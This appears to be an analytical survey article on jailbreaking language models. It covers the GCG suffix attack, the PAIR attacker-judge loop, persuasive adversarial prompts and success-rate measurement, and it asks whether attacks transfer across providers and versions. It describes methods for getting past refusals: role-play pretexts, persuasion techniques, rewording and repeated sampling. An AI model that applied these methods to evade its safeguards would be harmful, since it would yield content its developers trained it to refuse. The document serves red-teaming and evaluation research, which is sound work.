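# Social engineering and automated jailbreaks: do persuasion attacks on language models transfer between providers and versions?

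## Jailbreaks, social engineering and three meanings of transfer

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its developer trained it to refuse, such as help with weapons or fraud. Language models are programs that continue text, and the chat models built on them (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, or open models such as Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone can download) will attempt almost any other request. Since 2023 researchers have written programs that get past these refusals using ordinary prose. They often compare the method to social engineering, in which an attacker gets past security by manipulating people instead of breaking technology. Anyone who relies on refusals will want to know whether such an attack carries over from one company's model to another's, or from one version of a model to the next. These are several separate questions that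 need different experiments.

### How a model learns to refuse

A model trained only to predict text does not reliably refuse requests, and its training text includes harmful material. Developers train it to refuse afterwards. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which they give the model example requests with the answers they want and adjust its weights to make those answers more probable. If some examples pair a harmful request with a polite refusal, the model learns to refuse. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three small open models on 20,000 ordinary examples and only 1,000 refusals. The two larger models then refused more than 90% of harmful test requests.

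The same training also made the models refuse more than 20% of requests that only look harmful, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. This side effect is called over-refusal. Lu and colleagues attribute it to how training on one request affects the model's response to others. A training step on a harmful request x raises the probability of refusing another request x′ roughly in proportion to K(x′, x), a measure of how similarly the two requests act on the model's weights. Harmless requests with alarming words score as very similar to harmful ones, and ordinary fine-tuning hardly changes the score, so the model learns to refuse them too. A jailbreak seems to be the opposite case, a harmful request worded so that it scores as dissimilar to the harmful requests used in training. This is a natural guess from their result, but Lu and colleagues did not test it.

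Large developers usually add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. At OpenAI, the score for safety-related requests used to depend on whether the model had correctly complied or correctly refused. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* why OpenAI moved away from this. They asked its o3 model for the same technical information about fireworks in two wordings, one that read like an engineering exercise and one that sounded slightly more like a plan. o3 answered the first in full and flatly refused the second. It had learned to judge a request by its apparent intent, which a user can change by rewording the request.

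For GPT-5, OpenAI graded answers by multiplying two scores between 0 and 1, one for following the content policy and one for helpfulness. An unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is, while a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail can score well. The model still refuses openly malicious requests.

"Refusal training" covers several methods. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three open models to refuse in three ways: by supervised examples, by examples with written reasoning, and by preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. The method changed how the models computed a refusal internally. No method achieved all three goals: refusals that do not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct. If providers train differently, there is no reason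 to assume in advance that their models fail on the same inputs.

### Semantic and token-level jailbreaks

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token-level jailbreak treats the prompt as a string to optimise. The best-known program that does this, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a suffix to the harmful request and repeatedly changes its tokens to make a compliant answer more probable, over hundreds of thousands of queries. The final suffix is usually gibberish to a human reader. GCG needs the target's weights, so an attacker targeting a closed model has to find the suffix on an open one and hope that it works there too.

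Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, contrast such strings with prompt-level or semantic jailbreaks, which are fluent and work through their meaning. Their program, PAIR, uses one language model to write semantic jailbreaks for use on another. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, use a stricter definition, under which a jailbreak is semantic if its perplexity (a score of how surprising a text is to a reference model) is in the range of ordinary writing and it contains no short stretch whose removal would stop it working. GCG fails both tests, since nearly 90% of its strings have a perplexity above 1,000 and cutting off the suffix leaves the bare request.

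PAIR's prompts are readable arguments and role-plays, so it makes more sense to call them semantic than to group PAIR with the token-level attacks, as Pratap and colleagues do. They group it there because they consider its output statistically unusual too, but the evidence for that is mixed at best. When Chao and colleagues put a perplexity filter in front of Vicuna, an open model, GCG's success rate fell from 56% to 3% and PAIR's only from 88% to 81%, although PAIR's fell much more on GPT-3.5.

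A persuasion attack is a semantic jailbreak that relies on a technique people use to influence each other, such as a claim to authority or a small request that leads up to a larger one. Other semantic jailbreaks, such as a request hidden in fiction, may be fluent without being persuasive, so the success of semantic jailbreaks in general is weak evidence about persuasion attacks.

### Social engineering among people

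Suppose a caller rings a company's network centre during a snowstorm, poses as an employee stuck at home with work to finish, and gets the day's password without breaking any encryption. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security calls the invented story a pretext and describes how such attacks typically proceed. The attacker first researches the target and builds a credible pretext. The attacker then lowers the target's guard with a hook, which may be familiarity, sympathy, urgency, a threat or a cue of authority. Once the target hands over the information or does what the attacker asks, the attacker disengages, often to use what they gained against somebody else.

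Some manipulation works by stages. Influence at Work's *The Science of Persuasion*, a page by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, recounts a study in which researchers asked homeowners to put up a large, ugly road-safety sign on their front lawns. Very few agreed. In a similar neighbourhood nearby, where residents had agreed ten days earlier to display a small card for the same campaign, four times as many did. Cialdini files this under commitment, one of seven principles that he considers universal in human behaviour. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, with Cialdini among the co-authors, use the same seven:

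- Authority: people defer to credible experts and officials.
- Commitment, or consistency: people who have taken a position or a first step try to act in keeping with it.
- Liking: people say yes more readily to those they like, and praise, similarity and cooperation all produce liking.
- Reciprocity: people feel obliged to return what others have given them.
- Scarcity: people value a thing more when they can have less of it.
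- Social proof: people judge what is appropriate by what others like them do.
- Unity: people favour those with whom they share an identity, such as family.

These principles cover only part of what social engineers do. *PreScam* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how a scam will develop from its early messages, sorts scammers' tactics into nine kinds. It credits five to Cialdini: authority, liking, consistency, social proof, and scarcity together with urgency. The other four include pretext, fear and the promise of riches. An experiment on the seven principles therefore tests only part of the analogy between people and models, and a model that resisted all seven might still comply when given a convincing pretext.

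A clerk who has just turned away a suspicious caller will be on guard when the phone rings again, but a model reached through an API normally starts each conversation with no memory of the last. An attacker can therefore try a hundred times without earlier failures hurting later attempts, which has a large effect on measured success rates.

### Counting successes

In these experiments, an attacker writes the prompt, a target answers it, and a judge decides whether the answer counts as a jailbreak. The target is a language model, while the attacker and the judge can each be a language model or a person. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge as a function J(R; P), which takes the target's response R and the original harmful request P and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The measured success rate can depend heavily on the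 judge. For the same translation attacks, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports 96.0% success when the judge is a search for refusal phrases and 2.7% when it is a language model.

The attack success rate can be counted per attempt, as the share of all answers that are successful, or per request, as the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that papers generally report some version of the rate per request, and that the name is misleading because it sounds like a share of attacks.

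The two rates come apart quickly. Suppose a single attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. All K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% after ten attempts, about 60% after ninety and 98% after 392, even though the attack itself has not improved. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised. The paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own method on a Llama 2 model, against 31% for GCG. However, its method drew 392 answers for each request and kept the most promising one, while GCG got a single answer at the end of its optimisation, so the percentages do not show which attack is better.

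Real requests also differ in difficulty, which an average success rate per attempt doesn't show. Suppose two sets of 100 requests both average 10% per attempt. In the first, ten requests always succeed and ninety never do, so the success rate per request stays at 10% however many times the attacker tries. In the second, every attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, so the rate per request reaches about 88% after twenty attempts at each.

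Simply repeating a harmful request can get a model to comply, without any jailbreak. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to a small Llama 2 model. None succeeded on a single try, but when each was sent 100 times, half produced at least one answer that the language-model judge counted as a success. One of the researchers read the answers informally and put the share at 42%. Chouldechova and colleagues reached a success rate of 83% on a model of the same size, using different requests, 50 tries and a setting that makes the answers much more random. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on that model, under a slightly different judge. An attack that is allowed 50 tries should be compared with unmodified requests that also get 50 tries, and many published attacks have not been compared this way.

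### What "transfer" can mean

Suppose an attack works on model A, and the question is whether it transfers to model B. B may come from another provider or be the next version of A. The same measurements apply in both cases.

Prompt transfer means that the same text that worked on model A also works on model B. The experimenter saves the successful prompts and replays them. Method transfer means that the same procedure also succeeds when run afresh against B. The attacker may adapt to B's answers, and no single prompt has to work on both models. Chouldechova and colleagues reserve the term "transfer attack" for attacks constructed on one system and aimed at another, so they would call a fresh run against B a direct attack. Both usages are reasonable, but a reader who does not know which one a paper follows can badly misread its results. Chao and colleagues measured both prompt and method transfer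 for PAIR and reported them in separate tables.

Persuasion lift is compliance under persuasive wording minus compliance under matched neutral wording. Meincke and colleagues measured it with pairs of prompts that were similar in length, tone and context, but only one prompt in each pair used the persuasion principle being tested. If the lift appears in two models, both respond to the same kind of influence, though one may comply far more often than the other.

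The numbers in this example are invented. A program attacks model A with 100 harmful requests and finds one working prompt for each of 60 requests. On model B, 15 of those 60 prompts succeed. The program then starts from scratch on B, with the same number of tries, and finds working prompts for 50 of the 100 requests. In a separate test on B, neutral wording succeeds in 20% of single attempts and persuasive wording in 35%.

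| Measurement on B | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt transfer | 15 of 60 saved prompts | 25% |
| Method transfer | 50 of 100 requests (60 of 100 on A) | 50% |
| Persuasion lift | 35% − 20% | 15 percentage points |

Whether the attack transfers from A to B depends on what the reader wants to know. For somebody who keeps a blocklist of known prompts, the old prompts mostly don't transfer, since three quarters of them fail on B anyway. For somebody worried about an attacker with a copy of the program, the program works nearly as well on B as on A. For a psychologist, persuasion makes a modest difference on B, since neutral wording alone accounts for more than half of the 35%.

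Each figure also needs a check before anyone relies on it. The 60 prompts were selected because they succeeded on A, and some of them succeeded by luck. If only 45 succeeded again when replayed on A, the 15 on B should be compared with those 45. The method's 50% should be compared with the success rate of plain requests given the same number of tries. If every neutrally worded request had an independent 20% chance of success on each try, at least one of three tries would succeed for 49% of requests, and the program might be adding almost nothing. Persuasion lift cannot appear on requests that a model always refuses or always grants. Meincke and colleagues sensibly chose requests between those extremes, but this leaves open how persuasion affects the firmest refusals.

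Prompt transfer is especially easy to misread between versions of one model, because a developer can collect published jailbreaks and train the next version to refuse them. If none of the 60 old prompts works on the new version, the developer may have blocked those prompts and little else. The only way to find out is to run the attack method again on the new version. This run has to use the same attacker model as before, because a stronger attacker could raise the success rate even if the target has become harder to break.

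## PAIR (2023): an attacker model inspired by social engineering

Before PAIR, people mostly wrote semantic jailbreaks by hand, trying out characters, cover stories and excuses until one worked. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) automates this work with a language model. Chao and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania released it in October 2023 and revised the study in July 2024. The figures here come from the revision. Newer models have since replaced the ones they attacked, so the success rates are out of date, but researchers still use the method.

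### The argument

Chao and colleagues describe handwritten jailbreaks as based on social engineering. These jailbreaks can be very effective, but each one takes a person time and imagination to write. GCG generates suffixes automatically, but they are unreadable and take a lot of computation to find. PAIR is meant to avoid the drawbacks of both methods by having a language model write the manipulative prompts.

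The PAIR paper also explains why prompts that work through their meaning should transfer between models. Developers generally train their models on similar data, so the models should share weaknesses that these prompts can exploit. A suffix tuned to one model's weights is less likely to work on others.

PAIR writes ninety varied prompts and keeps whichever one works, so it may find jailbreaks even if the target's weakness has nothing to do with persuasion. Prompts could also transfer because models readily answer the requests behind them. To test the analogy with social engineering, researchers need to examine the successful prompts in detail. They also need to check the explanation of transfer against the models on which no prompts worked.

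### How the loop works

The attacker starts with a harmful request and an empty record of earlier attempts. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker reads the record and writes a prompt.
2. The target receives that prompt and nothing else, and answers it.
3. The judge reads the prompt and the answer and returns 1 for a jailbreak or 0 for a failure.
4. If the result is 1, the program saves the prompt and stops. Otherwise it adds the prompt, the answer and the score to the record, and the attacker tries again.

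With each new prompt, the attacker also writes a short assessment of why the previous one failed. Its system prompt comes in three versions, each with worked examples, which steer it towards role-play, logical appeal or the endorsement of an authority. These three categories follow a 2024 study of persuasion techniques.

The program runs 30 of these conversations, called streams, in parallel and gives each at most three rounds, so it sends the target at most 90 prompts per request.

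The main experiment used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, as the attacker and 100 harmful requests in ten categories. Chao and colleagues set each target's randomness to zero and collected only the first 150 tokens of each answer. To choose a judge of whether a jailbreak had succeeded, they compared six candidates with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 answers. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often (88%), but it counted 16% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, counted only 7% of them as jailbreaks, though it missed 47% of the real ones. They chose Llama Guard because they preferred to undercount jailbreaks.

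If the judge misses a jailbreak, PAIR keeps searching and may find another, but a false alarm ends the search and is recorded as a success. With up to 90 answers per request, there are many chances for a false alarm. Plain refusals don't seem to have caused any, since Claude-2 gave up to 9,000 answers without a single recorded success, but vague or half-compliant answers from the other models may have.

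### Direct results

The success rates are per request, with up to 90 prompts for each of the 100 requests. The last column gives the average for ten popular jailbreak templates that people wrote and shared online.

| Target | PAIR | Average queries per success | Human-written templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 10.0 | 56% |
| Gemini-Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 20% |
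| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 3% |
| Llama-2 | 4% | 56.0 | 0% |
| Claude-1 | 3% | 13.7 | 0% |
| Claude-2 | 0% | none succeeded | 0% |

The comparison with the templates is rough. PAIR had up to 90 tries at each request, while the last column averages over single templates. However, Chao and colleagues acknowledge that they picked the ten templates that worked best, which favors the templates.

GCG could attack only the two open models directly. It succeeded on 56% of requests against Vicuna and 2% against Llama-2. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the method. They write the task as minimising a loss,

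L = −log p(y | x, s),

where x is the harmful request, s is the suffix and y is an agreeable opening to the answer. The loss is small when the model is likely to begin by agreeing, and a model that has begun that way usually goes on to comply. The program uses the model's gradients to shortlist token changes, tests a batch of them and keeps the best. With 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, this comes to 256,000 queries per request. On Vicuna, GCG took 1.8 hours on a specialised processor, against about 34 seconds and three cents for PAIR.

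PAIR clearly needs few resources and works against some models. It is harder to tell how much of its success comes from manipulation, because the table has no row for plain requests. The useful comparison would be 90 neutral rewordings by the same attacker, since repeating the same request with the target's randomness at zero would mostly produce the same answer. Rewording alone can be very effective. When GCG's suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, a researcher on Zou's team spent up to 30 seconds per request rephrasing the readable part, and nearly all of the requests then succeeded.

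The percentages also depend on the test. On 50 requests from an older collection, AdvBench, with Vicuna as the attacker, PAIR's success rate was 10% on Llama-2 and 6% on each Claude model. GCG's success rate on Llama-2 was 54%, compared with 2% in the main experiment. Llama-2 and the Claude models were still far more resistant to PAIR than the other models.

### How many prompts transferred

To test transfer, Chao and colleagues took the prompts that had succeeded on GPT-4 and on Vicuna and sent them to the other models. They did the same with the GCG suffixes that had succeeded on Vicuna. They report percentages, so the counts in this table are calculated from the number of successes in the direct results: 48 for GPT-4, 88 for Vicuna and 56 for GCG.

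| Sent to | PAIR prompts found on GPT-4 | PAIR prompts found on Vicuna | GCG suffixes found on Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 34 of 48 (71%) | source | source |
| GPT-3.5 | 31 of 48 (65%) | 46 of 88 (52%) | 32 of 56 (57%) |
| GPT-4 | source | 24 of 88 (27%) | 2 of 56 (4%) |
| Gemini-Pro | 21 of 48 (44%) | 22 of 88 (25%) | 2 of 56 (4%) |
| Llama-2 | 1 of 48 (2%) | 1 of 88 (1%) | 0 of 56 (0%) |
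| Claude-1 | 1 of 48 (2%) | 1 of 88 (1%) | 0 of 56 (0%) |
| Claude-2 | 0 of 48 (0%) | 0 of 88 (0%) | 0 of 56 (0%) |

Chao and colleagues say that PAIR's attacks show "strong transferability". This is a fair description of transfers between GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, but it somewhat overstates the results for Gemini. It is wrong for Llama-2 and the two Claude models, where only four of 408 replays succeeded in total.

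The samples are also small. On GPT-3.5, 31 of 48 GPT-4 prompts succeeded, so the true rate could plausibly be from 50% to 77%. None of 48 succeeded on Claude-2, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

Prompts found on Vicuna broke GPT-3.5 on 46 of the original 100 requests, while those found on GPT-4 broke it on only 31. The GPT-4 prompts have a higher transfer rate, 65% against 52%, partly because they are a more selective set, limited to requests on which PAIR could break GPT-4. An attacker who wanted as many answers as possible from GPT-3.5 would have done better with the Vicuna prompts, which were also cheaper to produce.

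Prompt transfer was nearly as effective as method transfer on GPT-3.5, but much less effective on GPT-4 and Gemini. On GPT-3.5, prompts saved from Vicuna worked for 46 requests and a fresh run of PAIR worked for 51. The figures were 24 and 48 on GPT-4, and 22 and 73 on Gemini. Testing Gemini only with the saved prompts would have missed more than two thirds of the requests on which PAIR could break it. Both kinds of transfer mostly failed on Llama-2 and the Claude models.

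### The comparison with GCG

GCG succeeded slightly more often than PAIR when attacks were transferred from Vicuna to GPT-3.5 (57% to 52%). With samples of 56 and 88, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. PAIR's leads on GPT-4 (27% to 4%) and Gemini (25% to 4%) are too large to be due to chance.

Even so, these results don't show that semantic prompts inherently transfer better. Zou and colleagues optimised each transferable suffix over 25 requests and several models at once. Chao and colleagues ran GCG separately for each request on Vicuna alone, which leaves out the step meant to make suffixes transfer. That step can greatly improve transfer. In Zou and colleagues' study, suffixes optimised on Vicuna models worked on Claude-1 for 2.6% of requests, and adding a second family of open models raised this to 37.6%.

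OpenAI and Google also had time to respond to GCG, since Zou and colleagues had shared their results with them, Meta and Anthropic before publication. Single suffixes from that study had succeeded up to 34.5% of the time on an early GPT-4. The later GPT-4 that Chao and colleagues tested may have resisted GCG because OpenAI had trained it on such strings or filtered them out, though neither study establishes this.

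### A second measurement

*Tree of Attacks* (2023) includes a separate run of PAIR as the baseline for a new program called TAP. The run used 50 AdvBench requests, with Vicuna as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge. The paper reports the transfer results as counts.

In this run, 19 of the 30 prompts found on GPT-4 (63%) also worked on GPT-3.5 and 15 (50%) worked on Gemini-Pro, close to the earlier 65% and 44%. None worked on Llama-2. Seven worked on Claude 3 Opus, which is newer than the Claude models in the first study, and a new run of PAIR against it succeeded for 24% of requests. Claude 3 Opus therefore lacked the near-total resistance of Claude-1 and Claude-2.

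*Tree of Attacks* did not reproduce the first study's high transfer rates for attacks found on Vicuna. Only 8 of 47 prompts worked on GPT-3.5 (17%, against 52% in the first study), and only 4 of 50 GCG suffixes did (8%, against 57%). The two studies used different versions of GPT-3.5, different requests and different judges, any of which could explain the gap. The judging for transfer in *Tree of Attacks* was lenient, if anything, because GPT-4 graded each answer ten times and one positive verdict was enough. The high rate from Vicuna to GPT-3.5 seems specific to the first study's set-up.

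*Tree of Attacks* also suggests that PAIR may succeed only on requests that are easy to jailbreak on any model, which would inflate its transfer rate. This seems plausible to me for the GPT-4 prompts in both studies, which came from only 48 of 100 requests in one and 30 of 50 in the other.

 The way to find out would be to send the same requests to the second model in neutral wording and subtract.

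*JailbreakRadar* (2024), a comparison of jailbreak methods, comes closest to that check. It sent the prompts that PAIR had generated on Vicuna to seven other models, where they succeeded 38% of the time on average, no better than the 39% for the plain questions.

The average is misleading, though, because models would readily answer many of the questions without a jailbreak. Across the nine attack methods in the transfer test, replayed prompts raised success on questions about illegal activities from 3% to 24%, and on breaches of privacy from 4% to 20%. On adult content they lowered it from 80% to 57%. A jailbreak prompt can evidently make a model refuse a question it would otherwise have answered. These breakdowns pool all nine methods, so they don't give the most important number, PAIR's own gain on questions that models usually refuse.

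### Do similar training data explain the transfer?

Vicuna and Llama-2 are a good test of the idea that prompts transfer because models share training data. The version of Vicuna in the first study is a fine-tuned Llama 2, so the two models share the same pretraining. If similar data were enough, prompts should transfer between them more easily than between almost any other pair, but only one of the 88 Vicuna prompts worked on Llama-2.

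The obvious difference is that Meta then trained its chat model extensively to refuse, while Vicuna's developers added no specific safeguards, as *JailbreakRadar* points out. Chao and colleagues credit safety fine-tuning for Llama-2's and Claude's resistance. Shared data may well give models the same weaknesses, but refusal training seems to determine whether a given prompt can exploit them.

Later evidence supports this. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran PAIR and three similar attacks across more than 600 attacker-target pairs. More capable targets were generally harder to break. Four early Llama models, including all three sizes of Llama 2, resisted much better than their general ability predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues suspect this was because of the models' safety training.

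Similar fine-tuning could also produce transfer. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, and Zou and colleagues suggest that this may be why suffixes found on Vicuna worked so well on GPT models. This training would also explain why PAIR and GCG did about equally well on GPT-3.5 in the first study. If attacks transferred because of their meaning, GCG's gibberish suffixes should have done worse. The low rates in the second measurement weaken the fine-tuning explanation too, so the link between Vicuna and GPT-3.5 is poor evidence for any general theory of transfer.

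### How far the likeness to manipulation goes

PAIR resembles a social engineer most in its use of pretexts. When Chao and colleagues tested the three versions of the attacker's instructions separately, the role-play version found 82 of the 88 jailbreaks on Vicuna. The other two versions may have found many of the same jailbreaks, but only six required one of them. Authority, the only one of the three approaches that is among Cialdini's seven principles, typically did worst. PAIR's results are therefore much better evidence that role-play gets past refusals than that models defer to experts. Since Mixtral wrote all the appeals, authority could also have done poorly because Mixtral writes appeals to authority less well.

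Role-play is also an imperfect match for a pretext. The caller in the snowstorm gets the password because the clerk believes the story, but a model can write a character's lines without relying on the story being true.

PAIR's attacker also resembles a social engineer in that it reads a refusal and changes its approach, but it seems to gain little from this. In tests on Vicuna with up to twelve rounds per stream, most successes came in the first round, before there was any refusal to learn from, or in the second. In streams of more than 50 rounds, performance fell because the attacker got stuck repeating itself.

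Two further tests support this reading. Chao and colleagues removed the attacker's written assessments, and the success rate on Vicuna fell from 93% to 87%. The same attacker and target had scored 88% in the main experiment, so the six-point difference may mostly be variation between runs. Removing the worked examples had a larger effect, lowering the success rate to 76%. Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacker fixed and changed the judge that gave it feedback. Better judges picked out the most promising prompt more reliably, but the share of requests for which at least one of 25 prompts succeeded hardly changed.

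PAIR therefore relies more on running thirty separate conversations, each trying one or two approaches, than on persisting in any one of them. *Tree of Attacks* found that many of the opening prompts used nearly identical strategies, and that most of the attacker's prompts had drifted away from the original request. Its method, TAP, has the attacker write several variations at each step and discards the irrelevant ones before they reach the target. On GPT-4 Turbo, this raised the success rate from 44% to 84% with about half as many queries.

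Some evidence suggests that a good attacker needs social skill. Panfilov and colleagues fine-tuned attacker models to remove their refusals, then compared the models' attack success with their scores on a broad academic test. Success correlated more strongly with scores on the social-science parts of the test than with scores on the scientific and technical parts. The researchers claim only a correlation, and models that do well in one subject tend to do well in all of them. The finding is also limited to the attacker, because a model that understands people may write better cover stories even if the target does not respond to them as a person would.

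The analogy with social engineering is weakest in the conditions of the attack. PAIR's ninety tries cost pennies, and the target model has no memory of any of them. The lack of memory is partly due to the experimental setup, because a provider can keep logs and notice an account that sends dozens of versions of one forbidden request, even if the model can't.

The lack of memory also rules out some of the most familiar human techniques. Each PAIR prompt has to succeed by itself, so the attacker cannot win a small concession from the target and build on it, as the researchers with the road-safety signs did. Chao and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work, so PAIR's results don't show whether gradual commitment works on language models.

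Finally, a suspicious clerk can hang up and call the employee back on the number in the company's files. The target models in these experiments received only the text of the prompt and could not check who had written it. A person in that position would also be easy to fool. Refusal training can teach a model to give less weight to claims about who is asking, but the model will then refuse some people whose claims are true.

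## Persuasive adversarial prompts (2024): forty persuasion techniques tried on GPT, Llama and Claude

PAIR's attacker may use any argument or story it can write, so its successes are poor evidence about which kinds of persuasion work on a model. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) drew up a list of persuasion techniques from social science and tested them one at a time. The list includes two of PAIR's three approaches, logical appeal and authority endorsement, but not role-play. The models they attacked date from 2023 and have since been superseded, but the reported success rate of over 92% still needs explaining.

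### Forty techniques from social science

Zeng and colleagues sort earlier attacks by how they treat the model. GCG treats it as an algorithm, while PAIR and most handwritten jailbreaks treat it as something that follows instructions, including ones to enter a fictional scene. Zeng and colleagues wanted to treat it as a conversation partner, on the theory that a model trained on human writing may yield to the ordinary pressures people put on each other.

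Zeng and colleagues compiled 40 techniques from psychology, communication research, sociology and marketing. Each has a name, a definition and an example of using it to persuade a smoker to quit. The techniques are grouped under 13 strategies according to the text, but the table lists 15. They call 31 of the techniques ethical, including logical appeal, expert endorsement, compliments and time pressure. They call the other nine, such as threats, false promises and misrepresentation, unethical because they harm the person being persuaded.

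This list covers more of social engineering than Cialdini's seven principles do. Misrepresentation, for example, includes pretexts such as posing as a professional with a good reason to ask. Some labels have different meanings from Cialdini's. "Reciprocity" here means adapting to the other person's way of speaking, and Cialdini's principle is closer to the technique called "favor". The number 40 isn't definitive, and *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a scheme for detecting jailbreaks, condenses the list to six categories.

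Zeng and colleagues needed a model to apply the techniques at scale, but GPT-4 sometimes refused to rewrite a request or quietly made it harmless. They therefore fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on small sets of examples, each containing a plain request, a technique and a rewritten request. The fine-tuned model, which they did not release, takes any request and the name of a technique and produces what they call a persuasive adversarial prompt (PAP).

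GPT-4 acted as the judge, comparing each answer with the original plain request and scoring its harmfulness from 1 to 5. Only a 5 counted as a jailbreak. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared several automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, this judge's scores were on average 0.21 higher than the human ones. The strict threshold for a jailbreak should remove part of that excess, though Souly and colleagues did not measure how much.

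### The scan of GPT-3.5

The first experiment covered 14 risk categories from OpenAI's usage policies, with three requests in each. For every request, the rewriter produced 20 prompts per technique, for a total of 33,600 prompts (42 requests × 40 techniques × 20 prompts). The success rates in this experiment are per attempt.

GPT-3.5 refused all the requests when they were worded plainly. Logical appeal and authority endorsement were among the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60% in some categories, and threats were among the least effective. Persuasion worked most often on requests involving fraud and illegal activity. It worked less often on hate, harassment and violence, perhaps because developers have clearer definitions of those to train on.

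The ranking of techniques also changed with the subject of the request. Logical appeal worked well on requests about practising law without a licence and poorly on requests about political campaigning, while appeals to negative emotions did the reverse. A different mix of requests could therefore have changed which techniques ranked highest overall.

Three annotators checked a sample of 240 prompts and found that 93% applied the intended technique correctly. At most 10% overlapped with role-play or fictional scenes. Zeng and colleagues don't report how many of the prompts still asked for the same thing as the original request, which is a serious omission. In one printed example, a request for tips on defrauding old people becomes a question about how such scams work, so that others can guard against them. GPT-3.5 replied with the sort of description found in a fraud-prevention leaflet, and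 the paper lists this as a successful jailbreak. The logical appeal may have worked, or the model may just have answered a more innocent question. The experiment did not include a neutral prompt asking the same softened question, which would be needed to tell these explanations apart.

### Up to 400 attempts per request

For the second experiment, Zeng and colleagues retrained the rewriter on 230 prompts that had succeeded against GPT-3.5 in the scan. They then attacked five models with 50 requests from AdvBench. The program tried one technique after another, each in a new conversation, until the judge reported a jailbreak. A full pass through all 40 techniques counted as one trial.

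The table shows success rates per request. PAP had three trials, or up to 120 prompts, and PAIR had the same number. The GCG suffixes came from open models.

| Target | PAP | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7B) | 68% | 30% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 42% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 54% | 0% |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 4% | 4% |

With ten trials, PAP reached 92% on Llama-2, 94% on GPT-3.5 and 92% on GPT-4. These are the figures behind the claim of "over 92%", and ten trials means up to 400 attempts at each request. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, a rate of 92% would require

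1 − (1 − p)^400 = 0.92,

which gives p ≈ 0.6%. About one working prompt in 160 would be enough. In reality some requests fall on the first few attempts and others never do, but a reader who sees 92% and imagines a model that usually gives in to persuasion has the wrong picture.

The experiment also did not compare PAP with plain requests sent equally often. PAP's 68% success rate on Llama 2, with up to 120 prompts, is not far above the 50% that Nguyen, Menon and colleagues reached on a small Llama 2 model by repeating plain requests 100 times. The set-up also seems to have made attacks in general more likely to succeed. PAIR succeeded on 30% of requests against Llama 2 in this experiment, but Chao and colleagues measured 10% on the same collection, with somewhat fewer prompts and a different judge.

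Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a standard test of attacks and defences, provide the missing comparison. They used the five most effective techniques from the scan and, since the trained rewriter was not available, had the open model Mixtral write the prompts. These are their success rates per attempt on 200 ordinary harmful requests:

| Target | Persuasive prompts | Plain requests |
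|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 10.8% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 10.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 11.1% | 7.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 7.4% | 11.5% |
| Claude 2 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

On these numbers, persuasion hardly helps. Much of the large gap between them and Zeng and colleagues' results could come from counting successes per attempt here and per request there. At 0.7% per attempt, 120 independent attempts would succeed on 57% of requests and 400 would succeed on 94%. Zeng and colleagues measured 68% and 92% on the same Llama model. The match is partly luck, because the requests, the rewriter and the judge were all different.

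However, *HarmBench* probably underrates persuasion. Zephyr, a target model with no training to avoid harmful answers, complied with 83% of the plain requests but only 31% of the persuasive versions. It can't have become that much more cautious, so Mixtral, which wrote the persuasive versions, must often have changed the request so much that even a full answer no longer counted as compliance. Souly and colleagues ran 37 jailbreak methods on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1, using 313 requests that models normally refuse and a judge that gives credit only for specific, convincing answers. PAP and PAIR were the most effective single methods, a much more favourable result for persuasion. The results evidently depend heavily on the quality of the rewriting and on using requests that models normally refuse.

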